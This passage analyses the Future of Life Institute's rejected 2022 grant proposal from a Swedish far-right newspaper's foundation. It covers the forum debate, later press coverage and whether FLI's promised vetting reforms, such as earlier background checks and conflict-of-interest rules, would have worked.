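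Hashim agreed that he had been too hasty and wrote that he should have had more sympathy for FLI's situation. He said he had been upset after the Bostrom affair and had wanted to show other non-white members that the movement was not racist. Habiba Banu thought Bensinger's summary had treated Hashim unfairly, and said he had already apologised to Tegmark for jumping to conclusions. But Hashim still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far, and thought FLI should have given Expo more of the information it later published.

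Bensinger's critics answered that his timeline began too late. One reader wanted it to begin in November, when FLI says it rejected the proposal, or at least on 15 December, when Expo's questions arrived. On that view, FLI had 29 days to prepare for an article it should have expected. Jason later explained that by "stonewalling" he had meant FLI's treatment of Expo during that month, not its silence on the forum. Bensinger accepted this and corrected his timeline, though he wished Jason had been clearer at the time. Jason's original comment had referred to a statement "here", so Bensinger's first reading was reasonable.

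Bensinger also defended FLI's silence before publication. He argued that many press inquiries never lead to an article, and that an organisation often does better to wait and see what a journalist prints. This is a sensible reason not to issue a public statement in December, but a much weaker reason for telling Expo so little. A fuller private answer would not have publicised anything and might have made the article more favourable to FLI.

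Both sides had a good point, the defenders about the forum and the critics about Expo. The forum had no right to an answer within hours. Expo had asked specific questions about a signed letter and had waited four weeks, so its complaint was fair, even allowing for the death in Tegmark's family.

### Conditional condemnation

Readers also disagreed about the claims that Hashim and Jason had hedged with "if". One reader noted that, because of the hedging, nothing they wrote was strictly untrue. The same reader thought the forum was applying a double standard, because many members had defended Bostrom's apology on the grounds that he believed what it said. Another replied that avoiding falsehood is not the same as trying to find the truth, and that a commenter trying to find it would have first stressed the need to hear FLI's side and only then mentioned condemnation.

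However, Hashim's harshest criticism applied only if FLI had *knowingly* agreed to fund neo-Nazis, which FLI denies. His complaint about FLI's silence had no such condition, and it was the criticism he most clearly regretted.

Some readers objected less to Hashim's wording than to his job, arguing that a movement's head of communications cannot criticise another organisation in a purely personal capacity. One asked whether he had contacted FLI first. Another compared FLI's response time with CEA's own after the FTX collapse. CEA had taken four days to publish a statement, which this reader considered reasonable. FLI published its first statement in under two days and its full one in five. The comparison favours FLI, although FLI had a month's warning from Expo.

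Bensinger objected to claims that went beyond the evidence, but he did not share the objection to Hashim's job. He himself worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he wanted employees of such organisations to voice their personal views more often, including criticism of one another. He thought more candour might have exposed the problems with Bankman-Fried sooner.

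### Whether the criticism helped

Titotal argued that the critics had done FLI a favour, because without them its final statement would have been "a lot worse". After reading the replies, titotal called this remark too glib and accepted that some people had been far too quick to assume malice, but still thought the first statement deserved criticism.

The order of events supports titotal. Forum readers complained that the first statement did not condemn Nazism by name, and FLI added such a condemnation on 16 January. The addition answers the complaint so directly that the forum's criticism very probably prompted it. Readers also asked why FLI had liked the proposal and what its checks had found, and FLI addressed both questions two days later. FLI acknowledged in the full statement that people had asked "challenging, reasonable questions", including on social media. It might have published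 something similar without the forum, since Expo had raised many of the same points.

One reader who had earlier wondered whether Tegmark was drifting towards the far right found the addition reassuring and now thought FLI had made an honest mistake. This reader also thought that dissecting every public statement was damaging the community. Another disagreed, arguing that outsiders often quote the forum as evidence of what effective altruists think and would have taken silence as approval of the first statement.

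Bensinger suggested that the fierce comments on the forum could have pushed Tegmark to answer in a hurry. If so, they helped cause his poor first statement as well as the better one that followed. Tegmark has not explained how he came to write the first statement.

FLI's strongest defenders thought it had nothing to correct. One wrote that FLI "did nothing wrong" and that its system had worked. Another, Lumpyproletariat, worried less about the harm to FLI than about the effect on other funders. After seeing one charity attacked over a grant it never paid, they might avoid unknown applicants and unusual projects, including some that could save lives. This is a real danger of public outrage, but the case is a poor example of it. FLI's critics objected that the applicants ran a newspaper with a published record of antisemitism, not that they were obscure or their project strange. A funder can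 check for such a record without giving up on risky ideas.

### Readers who stayed unconvinced

Opinion shifted sharply in FLI's favour after the full statement. A CEA employee, writing in a personal capacity, worried that people were moving too quickly from condemning FLI to excusing it. Several readers still wanted to know how the proposal had passed the first check, and one, LGS, felt "lied to" because the letter of intent and the later statement seemed incompatible.

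The founder of 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that had received money from FLI board member Jaan Tallinn, was among those who remained dissatisfied. He disclosed the funding and praised Tallinn's generosity and Tegmark's science, but he called the statement understandably one-sided public relations and wanted an analysis of what had caused the mistake. He also feared that loyalty within the movement was leading readers to trust FLI too easily. His criticism carries some weight because he had a financial reason to stay on good terms with Tallinn.

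The user Linch set a calendar reminder to ignore the controversy for a month, then briefly searched the forum and Google and found nothing new. Linch had calmed down but was still "more than a bit worried" about how FLI had come so close to making the grant. Linch hoped that FLI either had a good explanation it could not share or had quietly improved its grantmaking. Another user, Guy Raveh, doubted both. A brief search could easily have missed an update and could not have detected private changes, but no fuller public account from FLI has come to light since.

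### Early guesses that held up

On the first thread, one reader thought the story more likely than not contained a "major misrepresentation". The reader suggested that FLI might have approved the grant subject to due diligence and then stopped it during those checks, or that someone might have forged the letter. Other readers disagreed heavily at first, and the comment's agreement score was at one point −31. After the full statement, others called the comment "entirely correct" and urged those who had voted against it to reconsider.

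The first explanation matches FLI's account. The second, forgery, was wrong, and a Swedish reader familiar with Expo had put the risk of it below 5 per cent. The reader was also wrong to suspect a major misrepresentation. Expo had already reported that FLI had paid nothing and that its lawyers attributed the decision to due diligence. The correct guess was therefore close to what the lawyers had told Expo, although the reader deserves credit for taking it seriously when most others did not.

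The same reader had expected such a mistake to be only "mildly embarrassing". Titotal and a user called JWS both thought this understated the problem. JWS had written one of the first thread's longest and angriest comments, but later accepted that ignorance was the correct explanation. JWS withdrew several claims, including that the newspaper was "openly" far-right, but still thought the comment had revealed useful facts.

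Another early reader assumed that FLI had relied on material from the newspaper, or on other people's word, without an independent review. FLI's later description of its initial vetting largely supports this. Jason predicted that admitting support for the newspaper would be a "death knell" for FLI. That prediction is harder to judge, because FLI admitted that its vetting had failed but never that it supported the newspaper's views.

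### Press, donors and partners

The press paid much less attention to the affair than the forum did. Apart from Expo's article, the only contemporary news report found so far is from VICE World News on 19 January. No report from Sweden's major newspapers or broadcasters has turned up, which is surprising given Tegmark's fame there. On 14 January the technology blogger Werdmuller (2023) linked to Expo's story and reproduced its summary without comment. The summary included the fact that FLI had "offered a grant" but omitted that the money was never paid.

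FLI's donors, including Musk and Buterin, were equally quiet, and no donor, adviser or partner organisation is known to have publicly broken with FLI over the affair. CEA is not known to have issued an official statement either, and its employees spoke only for themselves. Supporters may have complained privately or stopped giving without announcing it.

Musk, at least, was still willing to support FLI publicly. In March 2023, about two months after Expo's article, he signed its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. So did the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter made FLI far better known and brought it many new critics. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whose work the letter cited, argued that it served the priorities of FLI's supporters and neglected harms that AI was already causing. No prominent criticism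 of the letter is known to have cited the Nya Dagbladet affair.

### Later mentions

FLI's October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence and its March 2026 declaration on "pro-human" AI both attracted support from the left and the right, including from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. There is no documented example of anyone connecting this outreach with FLI's defence in January 2023 of engaging with people across the political spectrum. Major American news outlets also covered Tegmark and his campaigns in 2025 and 2026, but no mention of the grant in that coverage has come to light.

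The affair is now covered mainly in short paragraphs in the online encyclopedia entries on Tegmark and FLI, both of which contain small distortions. The entry on Tegmark reports only an allegation that he signed the letter of intent, although FLI has acknowledged writing the letter. The entry on FLI repeats the claim that FLI "immediately revoked" the grant, which is close to the wording in VICE's report that FLI disputed.

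## The changes to grantmaking and whether they would have worked

FLI promised three times within four days to improve its grantmaking. Tegmark added a promise of better processes to his forum comment on 16 January 2023, and VICE World News quoted him three days later as "working on improving our future vetting procedures". FLI explained what it would do differently only in the statement of 18 January.

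### What FLI announced

In that statement, the Future of Life Institute made one specific promise and a general one to improve "the structure and process" of its grantmaking, with more internal review and, "in appropriate cases", external review.

FLI specifically promised to ask for more information about an applicant organisation, its personnel and its history unless the applicant was "already well-known to FLI" or "clearly unexceptionable", as a major university would be. It would evaluate this information before the proposal moved to further stages. FLI introduced the rule with the words "for starters", so it evidently expected to make other changes later.

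FLI gave no starting date for the changes and did not define "well-known" or "appropriate cases". It also did not say who would evaluate the information or whether it would tell the public when they were in place.

FLI had used external review before. According to its *Grants FAQ*, from its early years, all full proposals went through external, confidential review after an initial screening. Outside academics also chose the winners of its AI safety fellowships in 2022. The promise of external review could still have made a difference to grants for organisations, since the seven stages FLI lists for these include no outside panel. But an expert on AI or nuclear war would probably have judged the media project and paid little attention to its editors' politics, while someone who followed the Swedish far right would have recognised the newspaper at once. FLI did not say which kind of reviewer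 it had in mind.

In the discussion under *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, Shakeel Hashim, who had condemned FLI early on, said he was glad that it was rethinking its procedures. Another forum reader could not be sure that FLI had fixed the problem, because they did not understand how it had happened.

The second reader had a good point, because the right remedy depends on what the first vetters did. If they never searched for the newspaper's name, a rule requiring them to look into an applicant's history would help a great deal. If they did search but dismissed the label "far-right" as name-calling, they might have dismissed further information too. FLI has not said which happened.

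### The proposal under the new rule

The Nya Dagbladet Foundation was a few weeks old and not comparable to a major university. On a plain reading, the new rule would have applied to it at the second stage, initial vetting, before FLI decided to fund the proposal and told the applicants.

FLI would then have asked about the organisation, its staff and its past. The foundation had no past, so FLI could only have examined the newspaper's history. It would also have had to look at the newspaper's editors, above all Andersson, because of his past in the National Democrats and his editorial on the Holocaust.

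The proposal would probably have failed at this point, and Tegmark would not have signed the letter of intent. The best evidence is that FLI cited the newspaper's ethnopluralism to explain why it rejected the grant in November, and a simple search would have revealed that ethnopluralism in August.

This conclusion depends on FLI checking applicants' answers against other sources. FLI promised to "request and evaluate" information, but an applicant asked to describe itself will tend to leave out anything that might hurt its chances. Andersson could have sent a truthful CV that listed his work as editor and chief executive but not his party career. If FLI had relied on such answers, the proposal could have reached the due diligence stage again, as it did in 2022.

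It also depends on FLI having found the problem itself in November, before Expo asked about it. If it did not, there is no evidence that FLI's own checks could find such a problem at any stage.

The forum's requests for the November correspondence are therefore relevant to the reforms as well as to FLI's honesty. The founder of 1Day Sooner thought publishing it was the least FLI should do to show that this was an isolated incident. Publication would have shown whether FLI had a working check to move forward, though it would not have improved the vetting of future applicants.

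One forum reader wrote that FLI might do too little vetting overall, or might do a normal amount but be "spacing it out weirdly". The new rule would help in either case, because it requires more information and an earlier review of it.

### Applicants whom FLI already knows

The exception for organisations "well-known to FLI" is the weakest part of the rule. Even a small newspaper could qualify if people at FLI felt they knew it, for instance through the president's brother.

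A strict reading would still have caught the proposal, because neither the foundation nor the newspaper was well known to FLI. The foundation had only just been created, and FLI says it was unaware of the newspaper's "extreme nature" and history.

But FLI would have to apply the exception before it had investigated the applicant, when its staff could not tell how much they didn't know. If Shapiro had told his brother that the editors were serious journalists, FLI might well have believed that it knew enough. There is no evidence that he did, but applicants often gain a funder's trust through such assurances, and it is not clear that the announced changes would have prevented this.

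FLI could have closed this gap by limiting the exception to organisations it had already investigated or funded. A recommendation from a relative or friend would then never replace a background check. Such a recommendation could even be a reason for a closer check, because people tend to ask fewer questions when someone they trust recommends an applicant.

### The weaknesses that remained

FLI's handling of the proposal had at least four weaknesses. The announcement fully addressed only the first.

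| Weakness in 2022 | Change announced | Addressed? |
|---|---|---|
| FLI made its thorough background checks after telling the applicant of its intention | More information about unfamiliar organisations before a proposal advances | Yes, if FLI verifies the information |
| The letter of intent named registration as the only condition | None | No |
| The president's brother wrote for the newspaper, and FLI is not known to have managed the conflict | None | No |
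| Few people appear to have taken part in the decision | More internal review, and external review in some cases | Partly |

Earlier checks would make a misleading letter less harmful, because fewer proposals would fail after FLI had announced its approval, but the letter would still be inaccurate. One forum reader expected FLI to reword its letters so that applicants would know the status of their proposals and how much they could rely on the money. FLI announced neither this change nor the warning to third parties that another reader had wanted.

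Such a warning can be one sentence long. Open Philanthropy tells applicants that its awards are "conditional on completing legal due diligence prior to payment". If Tegmark's letter had included a similar sentence that also mentioned background checks, most of the criticism of its wording would have had no basis.

FLI now gives foreign applicants a warning of this kind. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, a call for projects on AI with a February 2026 deadline, explains that an approved foreign grantee must still pass checks on its legal status and on sanctions before FLI pays. This is clearer than the 2022 letter. It is not known whether FLI also includes the warning in its letters to successful applicants.

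The family connection needed a different remedy, which many foundations already had. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires directors, advisers and staff to disclose real, apparent or potential conflicts before a decision, and bars them from any decision in which they have a conflict. Its stated aim is to prevent improper benefits, whether financial or personal, and the appearance of them. Under such a policy, Tegmark would have had to tell his colleagues about Shapiro's articles. If they had judged the tie to be a conflict, he could not have taken part in the decision.

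FLI states on its finances page that its board has adopted rules to help protect against conflicts of interest, and that they apply equally to all five directors. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets out a procedure for directors, officers and committee members who become aware of a potential conflict. The policy is not restricted to financial conflicts, so Shapiro's unpaid writing could have counted as a conflict.

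The policy also lists situations that do not create a conflict by themselves. For example, a director may belong to another non-profit that seeks money from the same donors, or hold a position at an organisation that partners with FLI on a project. These exceptions are reasonable for people who sit on several boards, and they do not obviously cover a director whose brother writes for an applicant's newspaper.

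It is unclear whether the policy was in force in August 2022. When FLI answered the question about nepotism in January 2023, it pointed out that Tegmark's brother was unpaid but did not mention the policy. Saying that Tegmark had followed such a policy would have been a much better answer.

Adding reviewers can help only if one who objects can influence the decision. ARM Fund averages its managers' scores, so if two of three gave a proposal the maximum of +5 and the third gave it −5, the average would be about 1.7, below the fund's threshold, and the grant would fail. Under such a system, one reviewer who had read Andersson's editorial could have stopped the Nya Dagbladet grant. FLI promised more internal review but did not say how many people would have to agree or whether one could block a grant.

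Public staff information from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not show whether more people now take part in grantmaking. On the podcast page for its $25 million grants programme, launched in 2021, FLI named Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan as its grants team, alongside Tegmark. Its *About us* page now lists more than 20 full-time staff, mostly divided among policy, outreach and grantmaking, but does not give a number for each. In its 2026 call, FLI refers applicants to "our grants manager", and it also had one grants manager in 2022.

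The Future of Life Institute's board still has the same five members, including Tegmark and his wife, but the institute now lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair. This change may have reduced Tegmark's part in everyday grant decisions, though the institute is not known to have presented it as a response to the affair.

### FLI's procedures since 2023

If the Nya Dagbladet Foundation sent its proposal uninvited, FLI's current rules would have stopped it before the initial vetting. FLI states on its *Grantmaking work* page, "We do not accept unsolicited requests." Applicants must normally answer a published call, enter a contest or apply for a fellowship. FLI has never said how the proposal reached it, but in January 2023 it described itself as open to proposals from media organisations, which suggests that the rule was looser then.

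This restriction does less to protect FLI from applicants with personal connections. FLI also funds "collaborations" that support its own projects, and its 2026 call mentions earlier religious projects that received "bespoke grants". Someone with a contact at FLI could still be invited to apply, and excluding strangers may even make such contacts more valuable.

On the same page, FLI commits to nonviolence and says it does not fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment. This rule might have excluded the newspaper because Nordin endorsed the violent Nordic Resistance Movement, or because the newspaper published articles naming individual officials. But neither is a clear case of incitement, and the rule would not cover Andersson's editorial on the Holocaust. A ban on funding organisations that promote racism or antisemitism would have fitted the 2022 case much better,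 but the page does not include one.

The 2026 call comes closest to what FLI promised. Applicants must name the tax-exempt body that would receive the money, send CVs for all senior personnel and describe their previous work in up to 200 words. These requirements closely match the "organization, its personnel, and its history" in the 2023 statement. Confidential expert reviewers then assess the proposals. FLI expected most requests to be for $100,000 to $150,000, about the size of the grant it had promised the Swedish editors.

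FLI's request for applicants' CVs is only weak evidence of reform, because many research funders ask for them and FLI may have done so before 2023. Applicants also write all the material themselves. FLI tells reviewers to consider a project's relevance, expected impact and chance of results within a year, but does not mention what else the applicant publishes. The call forbids grantees to spend the money on lobbying or on advocacy unrelated to AI, but that rule does not exclude extremist recipients.

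The call also supports the guess on the forum that FLI's due diligence was meant for formalities, since FLI uses "due diligence" there for the legal checks on foreign grantees after approval. If FLI uses the term the same way for its other grants, any check of an applicant's views has to happen earlier, during proposal review.

Background checks have not become easier. The 16 winning projects include ones in Pakistan and India and one by a coalition of Islamic scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa. FLI requires proposals in English, but such applicants have probably published much of their work in other languages. FLI's president could read Nya Dagbladet in Swedish, but FLI may not have anyone who can read what these applicants have published.

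FLI's grants have also grown since its promise, from $9.9 million in 2023 to $26.7 million in 2025. Yet its grantmaking page lists only eight awards under "2025 Grants", its general heading for that year. One person could spend a full working day investigating each of those recipients and finish in less than two weeks.

No public account of how FLI carried out its promise has come to light. The search covered its grantmaking page, 2026 call, conflict-of-interest rules, pages on staff and finances, and *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which sends applicants to the grantmaking page. The grantmaking page links to the January 2023 statement but does not describe FLI's vetting. FLI's tax filings on ProPublica, which run to 2024, and its 2025 accounts show how much it spent but not how it chose recipients.

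FLI may have improved its checks without announcing it. A funder has some reason to keep the details private, since a dishonest applicant could use them to prepare better answers, but it can publish an outline without helping such applicants much. For example, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, a guide for applicants to a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has entries on which due diligence checks the fund requires and what happens to an applicant who fails them.
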